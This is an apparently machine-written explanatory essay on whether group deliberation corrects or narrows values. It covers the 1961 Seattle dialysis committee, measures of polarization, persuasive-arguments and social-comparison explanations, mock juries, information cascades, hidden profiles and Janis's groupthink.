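# Does Group Deliberation Protect Against Narrow Values or Hasten Them?

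## What does it mean for a group's values to narrow too soon?

Deliberation is discussion in which people exchange and weigh reasons before they judge. Political theorists recommend it because group members can correct one another's mistakes and raise considerations that each would have missed alone. But psychologists and legal scholars have described how people in groups seek approval and avoid disagreement, so they may converge on one opinion, or move to a more extreme one, whatever its merits. Much of the research on both sides deals with facts and public policy. Values, meaning views about what is good and which things matter more than others, are harder to study because a group's conclusion usually can't be checked against a known answer. The subject now also includes AI systems, which draft compromise statements for groups and advise very large numbers of people separately.

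### A committee in Seattle

In the summer of 1961 seven Seattle residents began meeting to decide which patients with fatal kidney disease would get a place on the city's few dialysis machines. The county medical society had appointed a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. Doctors screened out medically unsuitable patients and left the choice among the rest to the committee's conscience. The journalist Shana Alexander (1962) described the committee's work in *Life* and reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. With five candidates for two places, the committee took an hour and a half to choose an aircraft worker with six children and a small businessman who was active in his church. It passed over a chemist, an accountant and a housewife whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle.

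Some of what happened in that room looks like learning. The state official doubted that the aircraft worker could ever return to his job, but the labor leader knew from experience that the employer would do everything possible to take him back. When the surgeon cited church work as a sign of moral strength, the lawyer answered that it would also help the man endure a lingering death. But Alexander also reports that members tried not to "inflict" their private doubts on one another. The minister told her he felt forced into decisions he had no right to make. The lawyer believed in theory that a man's contribution to society should decide the choice, but he was unsure that a great symphony would matter more to him than the needs of a woman with six children.

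The objections in her reconstruction are about how to apply factors the committee had already adopted, including sex, marital status, number of dependents, net worth, education and occupation. The members had considered a lottery instead at their first meeting, Sanford recounts in *What Scribner Wrought*, a legal history of dialysis, but they dropped the idea. In 1967 two outside critics, David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, charged that the committee was measuring human worth by a "middle-class suburban value system" with no room for creative nonconformists.

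The meeting could have produced the same two names because its seven members improved one another's judgment, or because they had similar outlooks and avoided an awkward argument. Their agreement doesn't help us tell which happened.

### What deliberation requires, and what a group agrees about

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues call a discussion deliberative to the extent that it is substantive, inclusive, responsive and open-minded. Participants exchange relevant arguments and information that do not all favor one side, respond to what others have said, and seriously reconsider their own positions. Most everyday talk meets these conditions poorly, because people mostly talk with others like themselves and avoid what they disagree on. A group can deliberate well and still finish as divided as it started. By these conditions, the Seattle committee's discussion was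 reasonably substantive and responsive, but Sanders and Dukeminier in effect complained that it was not inclusive, because the reasons it considered came from one part of society.

It also matters whether the group is judging a fact, a policy, or a value. The labor leader's assertion that a widow with three children is likelier to remarry than a widow with six is a factual claim. Whether to give the machine to the aircraft worker is a policy preference. Whether dependents should count for more than education, or whether anyone should rank patients by their usefulness at all, is a question of value. Policy preferences depend on both factual beliefs and values, so people can agree on a policy for different reasons, and a dispute that sounds moral may end once someone supplies a fact.

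Luskin and colleagues define improvement in policy attitudes as movement toward a "full-consideration" attitude, the one a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection. They define this as the attitude most closely aligned with that person's values and interests. Nobody can observe it, but it gives meaning to the claim that discussion moved someone in the right direction. The standard is much less useful for judging changes in values, because it depends partly on those values. The researchers allow that discussion may help people see their own values more clearly, but when someone's values actually change, the standard changes too. Evidence that deliberation improves policy attitudes therefore doesn't bear on values without a further argument.

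### Four changes that look alike

In *Understanding Polarization*, Bramson, Grim and colleagues (2017) distinguish nine senses of "polarization". They argue that for any two of these senses, one can construct a case in which the first rises while the second stays the same or falls. Four kinds of change matter most for the narrowing of values.

Homogenization is a fall in the spread of views within a group. Group polarization is a shift in the group's average view toward the extreme it already leaned to, and a shift toward the midpoint is moderation. The gap between groups widens when their averages move apart, whatever happens to the spread of views within each. A group may also come to consider fewer options. The nearest measure that Bramson and colleagues offer for this is coverage, the share of possible positions that at least one person holds. Coverage works for unordered categories as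 well as points on a scale, but it can show the loss of an option only if the researcher counted that option among the possibilities. A survey asking the Seattle members how strongly they favored the aircraft worker over the chemist would not have recorded that the lottery had disappeared as an option.

Luskin and colleagues give exact measures for homogenization and polarization, on a scale where 0 is complete opposition, 1 is complete support and 0.5 is neutral. Homogenization is the standard deviation of the group's answers before discussion minus the standard deviation afterward:

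H = s₁ − s₂

The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical member is from the group's average, so H is positive when members have drawn together and negative when they have spread out. H reaches its maximum of 0.5 when a group starts with half its members at 0 and half at 1 and ends with everyone at a single point.

Polarization is the change in the group's mean, with a sign that depends on where the group began:

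P = (m₂ − m₁) × S

The means before and after deliberation are m₁ and m₂, and S is +1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. P is positive if the group moves toward the nearer extreme and negative if it moderates. But a group that starts with a mean of 0.6 and ends unanimously at 0 has a P of −0.6, which counts as strong moderation even though the group ended at an extreme. Interpreting P therefore requires the end point as well as the sign.

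Suppose two groups of five people rate the claim that a patient's usefulness to society should affect who gets treatment. Group A starts at 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and group B at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Each group discusses the claim separately, and afterward everyone in A is at 0.85 and everyone in B is at 0.15.

| | Mean before | Mean after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after | H | P |
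|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Group B | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| All ten people | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.35 | −0.09 | 0 |

Each group has become uniform and more extreme, and the gap between the group means has grown from 0.48 to 0.70. The ten people taken together are more dispersed than before, though their overall average has not changed. But they now hold two positions instead of eight, and the range of their answers has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.7. Whether opinion has narrowed therefore depends on how we measure it.

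In the example, the variance of all ten answers (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the variance within the groups and the variance between them. Before the discussions, the total was 0.068, of which 0.010 was within the groups. Afterward the total was 0.123, all of it between the groups. A pollster who looked only at the total would report rising disagreement and miss that everyone now agrees with the rest of their own group. This matters for correcting errors, because when a group disagrees internally, its members hear objections from one another. After the discussions, a member of A who wants to hear an objection must find someone from B.

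### Learning, conforming and keeping quiet

H and P describe where people ended up, but the same movement can have good or bad causes. Luskin and colleagues contrast social dynamics with weighing the merits. Social dynamics, such as the wish for approval and the greater influence of assertive members, should on average make groups more uniform and more extreme. Weighing the merits can move views in either direction. It should bring people together if one-sided media and segregated neighborhoods have driven them further apart than full consideration would, and spread them out if ignorance and inattention have kept them near the middle. So the researchers treat averages over many groups as a rough diagnostic of how deliberative the discussions were, and they read little into any single group. Nobody measured H for the Seattle committee, but even a large value would not have shown whether its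 members converged for good or bad reasons.

We can learn a little more by tracking where each person ends up, as Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Polarization*. Suppose four people start at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If each moves halfway to the average, they finish at 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.65, in their original order. They could also finish at the same four points in a different order, with the person who began at 0.2 now at 0.55, the second at 0.35, the third at 0.65 and the last at 0.45. H is 0.11 in both cases. We would expect the first pattern if everyone simply drifted toward the group, whereas in the second some people have changed sides. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, captures the difference. It is the number of pairs of people who keep their relative order minus the number who swap, divided by the total number of pairs. τ is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

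Careless survey answers also change people's order relative to one another, so Goyal and colleagues compared participants in two large online Deliberative Polls with people who only answered the questions twice. The polls gave sampled citizens moderated discussions, balanced briefings and access to experts. There was more reordering among those who had deliberated. This result is suggestive, but τ is an imperfect guide to reasoning. One good argument can shift everyone by the same amount and leave the order intact, and a person who gives in to a forceful participant can change rank without being persuaded.

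All of these measures also take people's stated opinions at face value, which is risky when people answer aloud. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) seated each of about 200 students in Bern among five confederates, people secretly working with the experimenters, and asked the whole group yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. When the confederates said that trade unions should have more power, 72 percent of the students agreed, compared with 29 percent when the confederates said no. Across five questions the average difference was 38 percentage points, even though nobody gave reasons for their answers. The researchers did not measure what the students privately thought, and the questions were mild ones that many students may have thought little about before.

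Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, measured private views on a question that touched their participants' identity: whether Pennsylvania State University should have fired its revered football coach, Joe Paterno, after a child abuse scandal. Each of the 34 participants, nearly all of them students there, argued for half an hour or more with two to four confederates who took the opposite side. Coders watched the recordings for spoken changes of mind, and participants gave their private views in a secret ballot at the end.

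A third of the participants changed their opinion both aloud and on the ballot, and 47 percent changed neither. Another 10 percent gave way aloud but kept their original opinion on the ballot. The remaining 10 percent changed only on the ballot, and one of them told the experimenter that he agreed with the group but refused to admit it openly. In a comparison group of 24 people who read the same information and arguments alone, 8 percent changed their minds. Each of those 10 percent groups is only three or four people, and 16 of the participants came from a pilot without random assignment, so the exact percentages mean little. Comparing spoken opinions with ballots still shows that public agreement can overstate or understate private conviction. However, a changed ballot doesn't show whether the arguments or the group's unanimity changed someone's mind.

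### Why timing matters

Premature consensus is agreement that a group reaches before it has considered the relevant reasons and alternatives. The group may happen to be right, but if it is wrong, it may have trouble correcting itself. When engineers agree on a faulty design, the bridge may fail despite their agreement, which reveals the error. A mistaken value judgment seldom produces such evidence, so the correction usually has to come from someone who still holds the alternative and can voice it.

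A group can lose either of those. If members keep their doubts to themselves, a secret ballot or a direct question may bring the alternative back. If no member has doubts any longer, only outsiders can raise them, and there may be no such outsiders if the same values prevail everywhere. The extreme case is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes dominant and very hard to change. Seattle was far from that point, since some committee members had private doubts and outside critics had published theirs. The committee still went on choosing patients until 1971, when money from the state, private insurers and donors made the choice unnecessary.

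## Why does talk make like-minded groups more extreme?

In 1961, James Stoner asked groups to advise an imaginary person who had to choose between a safe course with a moderately good outcome and a risky one that could turn out much better. People favored the risky course considerably more after discussing the choice than before. Psychologists called this the "risky shift".

*The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) describes later experiments showing that discussion can also make groups more extreme on questions that don't involve risk. Moscovici and Zavalloni reported in 1969 that discussion strengthened French students' liking for de Gaulle and their dislike of Americans. The following year, Myers and Bishop found that discussion among people with similar racial attitudes widened the gap between high-prejudice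 and low-prejudice groups. In 1972 Myers and Arenson showed that groups move further in whichever direction they already leaned, which is not always toward risk. Myers and Lamm reviewed this effect in 1976 as group polarization. By 1995 Brauer and colleagues could cite more than 200 studies, in the laboratory and outside it. The effect appears reliably as long as all the members start with the same inclination.

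*The Law of Group Polarization*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), brought the finding to law and political theory, where he had found no sustained discussion of it. His law is that deliberation tends to move a group and its members toward a more extreme point in the direction they already favored. For example, he expects professors who support affirmative action to support it more firmly after they meet, and townspeople who tentatively favor gun control to become enthusiastic about it. Sunstein uses "deliberation" for almost any group discussion, including internet forums, and many of his examples would not meet the stricter conditions of Luskin and colleagues. In the experiments behind his law, participants supplied all the arguments themselves, whereas participants in Deliberative Polls receive briefing materials from the organizers. Sunstein noted that these polls do not polarize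 systematically and attributed this to the materials.

Sunstein asks why we should expect the result to be an improvement if talk simply pushes a group further in the direction it was already going. The answer depends on what causes the shift.

### A lopsided pool of arguments

According to one explanation, people know only some of the arguments for and against a position, and the ones they know determine their initial view. In discussion, they mostly voice the arguments that favor their own side. If everyone leans the same way, members hear new reasons for the view they already hold and few reasons against it.

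Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are discussing whether a hospital should give scarce organs to younger patients first, and each person's support for the rule is the share of the arguments they know that favor it. All three know one argument against the rule, that it treats an older person's life as worth less. Ana also knows two arguments in favor, that a younger patient has had less of life so far and will usually gain more years from the organ. Ben knows two others, that younger patients are more likely to have small children and tend to recover better from surgery. Carla thinks that many older people would want a young person to go first, and that age is easy to check. Each starts with two arguments for and one against, so their support is 0.67. After they share all their arguments, each knows six for and one against, and their support rises to 0.86. P, the measure of polarization, is 0.19,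 while H is zero because they agreed from the start.

Each member has learned four new arguments and adjusted accordingly, without reasoning carelessly or giving in to anyone. But the seven arguments are not a fair sample. None of the three has thought of the older patient who has already waited for years, or of the 70-year-old who is healthier than most people of 50, and talking to one another gave them no way to discover these omissions. If they had all known the same two arguments in favor, they would have had nothing new to tell one another and, on this explanation, would not have changed their views.

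In *Extremism and Social Learning*, Glaeser and Sunstein accept that rational updating of this kind can cause polarization. But they think it more often happens because people learn from others without correcting enough for the peculiarities of the setting. In the example, people would need to remember that three people who already favor a rule will mostly give reasons for it.

There is direct evidence that arguments alone can make people's views more extreme. In experiments by Burnstein and Vinokur in the 1970s, people read new arguments without learning what anyone else in the group thought, and their attitudes still shifted. Other researchers found that the number of arguments and the side they favored predicted how far a group would move well.

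### Comparison with other members

People can also become more extreme without hearing any arguments. According to the social-comparison explanation, many of us want others to see us as somewhat better than average, which on a political or moral question means holding the admired view a little more strongly than others do. Suppose three people each put their support for a cause at 0.7 and believe the others are at about 0.6. Each is comfortable at 0.7 because it seems slightly ahead of the group. When they talk, they find that everyone is at 0.7. Anyone who still wants to be ahead has to move to 0.8, and if all three do, the average rises to 0.8. The psychologist Roger Brown described virtue as being "different from the mean", as long as the difference is one that people admire and is not too large. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which people polarized after seeing only the group's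 average or the distribution of its answers.

For a time, psychologists treated the two explanations as rivals. Sanders and Baron argued in 1977 that comparison motivates people to shift and arguments make the shift easier. Burnstein and Vinokur (1977) replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that arguments alone are an adequate explanation, and that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient. Psychologists have kept both explanations. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* reports that both have held up over time, citing Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of earlier experiments as support.

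Learning that others agree can be a good reason to become more confident, if they reached their opinions independently. But people who want to be ahead of the group's average would become just as extreme if the group's view were wrong.

### Repeating one's own view

Both explanations concern what people learn from others, but people in a discussion also defend their own opinions, often several times. Brauer and colleagues suspected that this repetition alone makes opinions more extreme. They proposed that a person who keeps stating a view pays more and more attention to the features of the issue that fit it and gradually disregards the rest.

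This is difficult to test in an ordinary discussion, because when a group talks a lot about an issue, its members have many chances both to speak and to hear about it. The researchers therefore formed 35 groups of four students who agreed on five political issues, such as national health care or cuts to the military budget, and replaced open discussion with a timetable. Each student had 15 one-on-one meetings within the group, each lasting one minute. One student spoke for 30 seconds on an assigned issue while the other listened, and then they switched. Students stated their view on an issue from zero to six times, depending on the timetable, and this number was almost unrelated to how often they heard others speak about it.

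Afterward the students rated the issues on a 29-point scale, where the most extreme answers are 14 points from the middle. Each additional statement of a student's own view was associated with a rating 0.09 points more extreme, or about half a point for six statements. Hearing about the issue more often made no reliable difference. Hearing from one more person was associated with a rating 0.21 points more extreme, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. The effect of repetition is small, but it occurred when nobody could reply or object.

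The effect was much larger in some groups than in others, and recordings of 16 groups suggested a reason. Repeating a view made people more extreme mainly in groups whose members reused one another's arguments. To test this, the researchers let 46 groups of three talk more freely and privately told one member of each either to reuse the others' arguments or to avoid doing so. In groups where that member was told to reuse arguments, each additional statement of one's own view was associated with a 0.44-point increase in extremity. In the other groups, the figure was 0.14, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The finding is plausible but not secure, because the difference between the two kinds of group was only marginally significant until the researchers left out one group whose members had almost nothing to say about any issue.

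Brauer and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people feel validated when someone else uses their argument, and conclude that it must have been a good one. If Ben repeats Ana's point about years of life, she may become more confident in her view, even though she has heard no new reason for it and learned only that Ben thought her point worth repeating.

Two of the 46 groups turned out not to be like-minded. In each, a member who had marked a neutral answer beforehand heard the others argue strongly for one side and took the opposite one. The researchers reasonably excluded both groups from a study of people who agree, but these cases show that undecided members don't always follow the majority.

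### Two cities and three issues

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie (2006) looked for the same pattern among ordinary citizens discussing live political questions. They brought together 63 people in Colorado from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. Each group consisted of people from the same city and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples.

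The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative. As a result, the division between the two cities grew significantly. Opinions within the groups also became less diverse.

The Boulder and Colorado Springs groups moved in opposite directions on the same questions, including global warming, so discussion can't have been bringing both closer to a single right answer. People in both cities presumably felt that they had talked the matter through. Anyone who took the growing agreement in their group as a sign of being right would have had as much reason to do so in one city as in the other.

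Civil unions are a harder case because people's answers depend heavily on their values. By the full-consideration standard of Luskin and colleagues, a liberal and a conservative could both improve their views while moving further apart, and we can't rule out that this happened in Colorado. But full consideration includes the best arguments on the other side, which a group is unlikely to hear when nearly everyone in it leans one way. The experiment was also small and compared two cities with unusually distinct politics. It is good evidence that like-minded citizens can polarize on questions of value after talking, but weaker evidence of how often they do.

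### The severity shift in mock juries

Jurors who hear the same case often react to it in the same way, even though they aren't chosen for their agreement with one another. In *Deliberating about Dollars*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (2000) studied punitive damages using more than 500 mock juries made up of over 3,000 citizens eligible for jury service. Punitive damages are money that a court orders a defendant to pay as punishment, on top of compensation for the harm. The researchers compared jurors' individual judgments before deliberation with their juries' verdicts.

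When juries rated how severe the punishment should be, they polarized in the usual way. Deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. A jury's dollar award, however, was systematically higher than the median of the amounts its members had favored beforehand. The researchers call this the severity shift. In an example from Sunstein's 1999 paper, the jurors' individual awards have a median of $1 million and a mean of $1.5 million. Sunstein expects such a jury to award more than the median and perhaps more than the mean.

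The researchers explain the shift by a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. The imbalance in Ana's group was different, because it arose only from the arguments its members happened to know. With a rhetorical asymmetry, jurors who want a larger award have an advantage in the debate even if the jury starts out evenly divided and knows every argument on both sides.

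The dollar amounts that individual jurors choose are erratic and hard to predict, and deliberation made them more so instead of smoothing out individual quirks. Perhaps people have a fairly clear sense of how badly a defendant behaved but very little idea how many dollars this corresponds to, so a forceful argument or a large number can sway them a lot. Whatever the reason, judgments about punishment moved apart on one scale and upward on the other, so what we conclude about the effect of talk on moral judgments depends partly on the kind of answer the researchers asked for.

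### When the group starts out divided

If one-sided arguments drive polarization, a group that contains both sides should converge. Imagine that three opponents of the age rule join Ana, Ben and Carla. Each opponent knows two arguments against the rule and one in favor, and the six people together know six arguments on each side. After a complete exchange everyone knows all twelve, so everyone's support is 0.5, down from 0.67 for the supporters and up from 0.33 for the opponents. Social comparison suggests that the camps should instead move apart if the members of each camp want to be ahead of the others on their own side.

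Vinokur and Burnstein (1978), in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, tested these two predictions in two experiments with 455 undergraduates. They formed groups from two camps of similar size, one on each side of the question. The camps moved much closer together. The usual polarization of the whole group also appeared, but it was small by comparison. Both can happen in the same discussion. If one camp moves from 0.8 to 0.65 and an equally large one moves from 0.3 to 0.55, the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, while the average of the whole group rises from 0.55 to 0.60, slightly further in the direction it already leaned.

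The camps converged less on more popular topics. This fits the persuasive-arguments explanation, because people have probably already heard most of the arguments about a popular topic. The experiments are strong evidence that a group's makeup matters more than the act of talking, but they do not show that the camps reached better opinions.

### Like-minded groups that moderated

The result for divided groups is fairly consistent with Sunstein's law, since polarization is most reliable when members lean the same way. An experiment with real money is harder to reconcile with it. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, gave each of 216 participants in Karlsruhe, mostly students, ten points worth half a euro apiece. Participants chose how many to keep and how many to give to a local organization that supports refugees. They decided first alone, then by a vote in groups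 of three after an anonymous online chat, and then alone again.

The researchers called participants selfish if they kept more than six points in the first round and generous if they kept fewer. Some groups contained only selfish or only generous people, and the rest were mixed. The figures are the average number of points participants kept, or voted to keep.

| | Alone, before | Group vote | Alone, after |
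|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, selfish | 9.04 | 7.19 | 8.58 |
| Like-minded, generous | 2.94 | 3.42 | 2.86 |
| Mixed | 6.16 | 5.51 | 6.08 |

If the selfish groups had followed the law, they would have moved toward ten. Instead, they moved almost two points toward an equal split. They had less than one point of room to become more selfish, which could have hidden some polarization but could not have caused a drop this large. The generous groups also moved toward an equal split, but there were only 12 of them and the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

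The result also calls for caution because the researchers moved the line between selfish and generous from five points to six after seeing the first decisions. Their test for the selfish groups also treats 48 votes as separate, although they came from only 16 groups whose members had influenced one another. The tendency of people selected for an extreme first answer to give a less extreme one the next time can't explain much here, because the selfish participants went most of the way back to their original choices in the last round. Still, Jachimowicz and Puppe cite a Finnish experiment in which like-minded groups also moderated when they discussed immigration.

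In the chats, appeals to fairness were the most common arguments. Selfish participants often proposed keeping less than they had kept when alone, and some concealed their earlier choice. In some groups, the first proposal was an uncontroversial split, and the members avoided any real discussion. The selfish participants had made similar choices in private, but they seem to have shared a norm against those choices. Brown's remark about virtue applies here too. If people admire generosity, members of a selfish group have to become less selfish to look good, whereas a liberal in Boulder who wants to look good to other liberals has to move further left. This account is incomplete because it also implies that the generous groups should have become more generous, and they did not.

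Starting on the same side does not guarantee polarization, and it may matter whether members are willing to defend their shared position in front of one another. Jachimowicz and Puppe doubt that the chats persuaded anyone, because persuaded people would have stuck with the group's choice in their final decision. In 37 of the groups, members did not have to agree because the middle of their three votes decided the outcome, but in 29 of these all three voted for the same number anyway.

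## How do groups settle too soon despite private doubts?

Some of the groups in Karlsruhe accepted the first uncontroversial proposal and never discussed the alternatives. A group can settle too soon in this way without moving toward an extreme, even when its members know of good reasons against the result. They may trust the people who spoke before them, never discuss what only one of them knows, or expect to suffer for objecting.

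### When copying others is rational

Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new drug. The drug is equally likely to be better or worse than the old one, and every doctor wants to choose correctly. Each has one private piece of evidence, such as how a patient responded, that points to the right choice 70 percent of the time. The doctors can see their colleagues' choices but not the evidence behind them. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) analyzes decisions of this kind. An information cascade begins when a person does best by following the earlier choices regardless of their own evidence.

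Dev decides first. He has only his own evidence, so he adopts the drug if that evidence is favorable and rejects it otherwise. Elena decides next and can tell from his choice what he saw. If her evidence agrees with his, she makes the same choice. If it points the other way, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and she tosses a coin.

Suppose Dev and Elena have both adopted the drug, but Farid's evidence is unfavorable. Dev's evidence must have been favorable, and it cancels Farid's, which leaves only Elena's choice to consider. If the drug is better, she would follow Dev in adopting it 85 percent of the time: 70 percent because her own evidence was favorable and 15 percent because of the coin. If the drug is worse, she would do so 65 percent of the time. Farid therefore puts the probability that the drug is better at 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65), or 57 percent, so he should adopt it despite his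 own evidence.

Grace knows that Farid would have adopted the drug whatever he had seen, so she learns nothing from his choice. She is in the same position he was in, so she adopts it too, and so does everyone after her. The hundredth doctor sees 99 adoptions, but they contain no more information than the first two. If Dev and Elena choose differently, their choices cancel out, and Farid and Grace start again as if nobody had chosen.

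To see how often the line goes wrong, suppose the drug really is better.

| Dev and Elena's choices | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595 | Correct cascade |
| Both reject | 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195 | Wrong cascade |
| One adopts, one rejects | 0.21 | The next two start again |

The 0.49 is the chance that both doctors have favorable evidence, and the 0.09 is the chance that both have unfavorable evidence. Each 0.105 is the chance that their evidence conflicts in a particular order and Elena's coin flip matches Dev's choice (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5). If two doctors don't start a cascade, the next two face the same odds, so the line ends in a wrong cascade with probability 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25 percent. The chance that ten doctors choose without starting a cascade is only 0.04 percent.

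A doctor deciding alone would be wrong 30 percent of the time, so a line of thousands, which is wrong 25 percent of the time, does only slightly better. A majority vote among three doctors who each followed their own evidence would be right more often than the line, 78 percent of the time. The 25 percent figure assumes that Elena flips a coin when she is indifferent. If she instead trusts her own evidence, her choice always reveals it, and wrong cascades fall to about 16 percent.

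Bikhchandani and colleagues also found that everyone from the third person on is worse off if the first person is slightly better informed than the others rather than slightly worse. If Dev's evidence is right 71 percent of the time and the others' 70 percent, Elena should copy him whatever she has seen, and so should everyone after her. They are then all right 71 percent of the time. If Dev's accuracy is 69 percent, Elena relies on her own evidence and is right 70 percent of the time, slightly less often than in the first case. But later doctors can learn from both of them, and the line ends up right about 80 percent of the time. A committee whose most respected member speaks first may lose information in the same way.

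In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested whether people behave like this. Students had to guess which of two urns was being used. Two-thirds of the balls in one urn were of one kind, and two-thirds of those in the other were of the other kind. Each student privately saw one ball drawn from the urn, heard the earlier guesses, and then announced a guess, earning money if it was correct. Cascades formed in roughly seven out of ten rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to follow, and some settled on the wrong urn. In later experiments with longer lines of participants, cascades often broke and formed again because some people, unlike the doctors in the example, followed their own evidence anyway.

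New public information can also easily break a cascade. Suppose everyone has been adopting the drug for years, and a health agency then publishes an unfavorable study that has a 65 percent chance of being right, making it weaker evidence than any one doctor's own. A doctor whose own evidence is also unfavorable now puts the chance that the drug is better at 41 percent and rejects it. A doctor with favorable evidence still adopts it, so doctors' choices again reveal their evidence. This happens however many people have joined the cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public information when each person's own evidence is 75 percent accurate. The chance that a correct cascade is under way by the thousandth person is 81 percent without public information, 86 percent with an average of one new piece, and 98 percent with an average of ten.

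All this depends on people seeing one another's choices but not the reasons for them. If the doctors could see one another's evidence, the unfavorable cases would eventually outweigh a bad start. A committee that goes around the table collecting votes is therefore open to a cascade. Deliberating first should prevent one if members share what they know.

### What only one member knows

Groups that settle too soon often do so without private doubts. When Ana, Ben and Carla discussed the hospital's age rule, the arguments that only one of them knew all favored the view they already held. But unshared information may instead favor an option that nobody prefers. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates this with three people who must choose between options A and B. Of eleven equally convincing points, seven favor A and four favor B. All three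 people know the four points for B and one of the points for A, and each also knows two points for A that the others do not. Each therefore prefers B by four points to three, although together they know seven points for A. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

If the three told one another everything, they would all switch to A. Stasser and Titus expected that this often wouldn't happen, for two reasons. People argue for the option they prefer, which at the start is B, and a point that everyone knows has more people who might mention it. If each member of a group of four has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any point they know, a point known to all four comes up 76 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a point known to only one.

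To test this, they asked groups of four students to choose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each, and the remaining details were neutral. Some groups read everything. In others, each member read only two of A's good points but all of A's bad ones, along with all of B's good points and only one of B's bad ones. Between them, the four members still had the full descriptions. Rather than choose A, these groups tended to choose the candidate most members had preferred at the start. Memory tests before and after the discussion indicated that talking had preserved the students' distorted picture of the candidates.

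*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports the results of a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. They found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was divided among members than when everyone had all of it. Groups also mentioned far more shared than unshared information, a difference of two standard deviations.

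The problem persists in online chat. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had groups of three choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups began in disagreement, which might have made them look further. Members knew they would earn a bonus if all three chose the best candidate, but only 15 of the 46 groups that worked without help did so. Each of six facts about the best candidate was known to only one member, and these groups mentioned an average of 1.7 of them.

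Sharing more information would only partly solve this. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave participants partial information about job candidates, then the record of a discussion in which all the information was shared. The participants worked alone, with no group to please, but still hardly ever found the best candidate. People seem to judge new information by whether it fits the preference they have already formed. If a member does reveal a fact that conflicts with the others' preference, they may give it little weight.

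Group members also have a social reason to stick to common knowledge. According to *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, they may think better of one another's abilities when they talk about things everyone knows. People who already have high status need this approval less, and they bring up more unshared information than others do. A newcomer may therefore be the least likely to mention something important that only they know.

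### Janis and groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis studied groups whose members suppressed their doubts. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) he examined American foreign policy failures and concluded that the desire for agreement had kept the groups from appraising their options realistically. He thought this was most likely in a close-knit group that is cut off from outside opinion, has a leader who promotes a favored plan, lacks a regular procedure for comparing options, and has members with similar backgrounds. Stress adds to the danger, whether it comes from an outside threat, a recent failure, or a moral dilemma in which every workable option seems wrong.

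Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and take their group's morality for granted. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They censor their own doubts, mistake silence for agreement and pressure anyone who dissents, and some shield the group from unwelcome information. According to The Psychologist's summary, Janis said such groups therefore discuss only a few alternatives, ignore new information about the risks of their choice, make little use of experts and have no plan for failure.

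One of his cases was the Bay of Pigs. In April 1961 President Kennedy and his advisers approved a CIA plan to land about 1,400 Cuban exiles in Cuba, hoping to bring down Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, had opposed the plan in memos to Kennedy but said little against it in the meetings. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside and told him not to push the matter further because the president had made up his mind. Schlesinger later reproached himself for keeping so quiet.

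The story fits Janis's description well, but it also fits other explanations. Schlesinger may have deferred to military and intelligence officials who seemed to know more, or worried about his position, without particularly wanting the group to be united. Janis also chose his failures knowing how they had ended, and signs of bad discussion are easy to find in a decision that turned out badly. He included two successes for comparison, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Philip Tetlock (1979) analyzed public statements by leaders in both kinds of case. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues in simpler terms and spoke more favorably of the United States and its allies, as Janis would have expected, but they did not stereotype their opponents more.

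Experiments have supported parts of the theory. In some, discussion got worse when a leader pushed a particular solution or time was short. The evidence on close-knit groups is less favorable to Janis. In Carrie Leana's *A Partial Test of Janis' Groupthink Model* (1985), groups with directive leaders considered fewer solutions, but cohesive groups withheld less information than less cohesive ones. This makes sense if people find it easier to disagree with friends.

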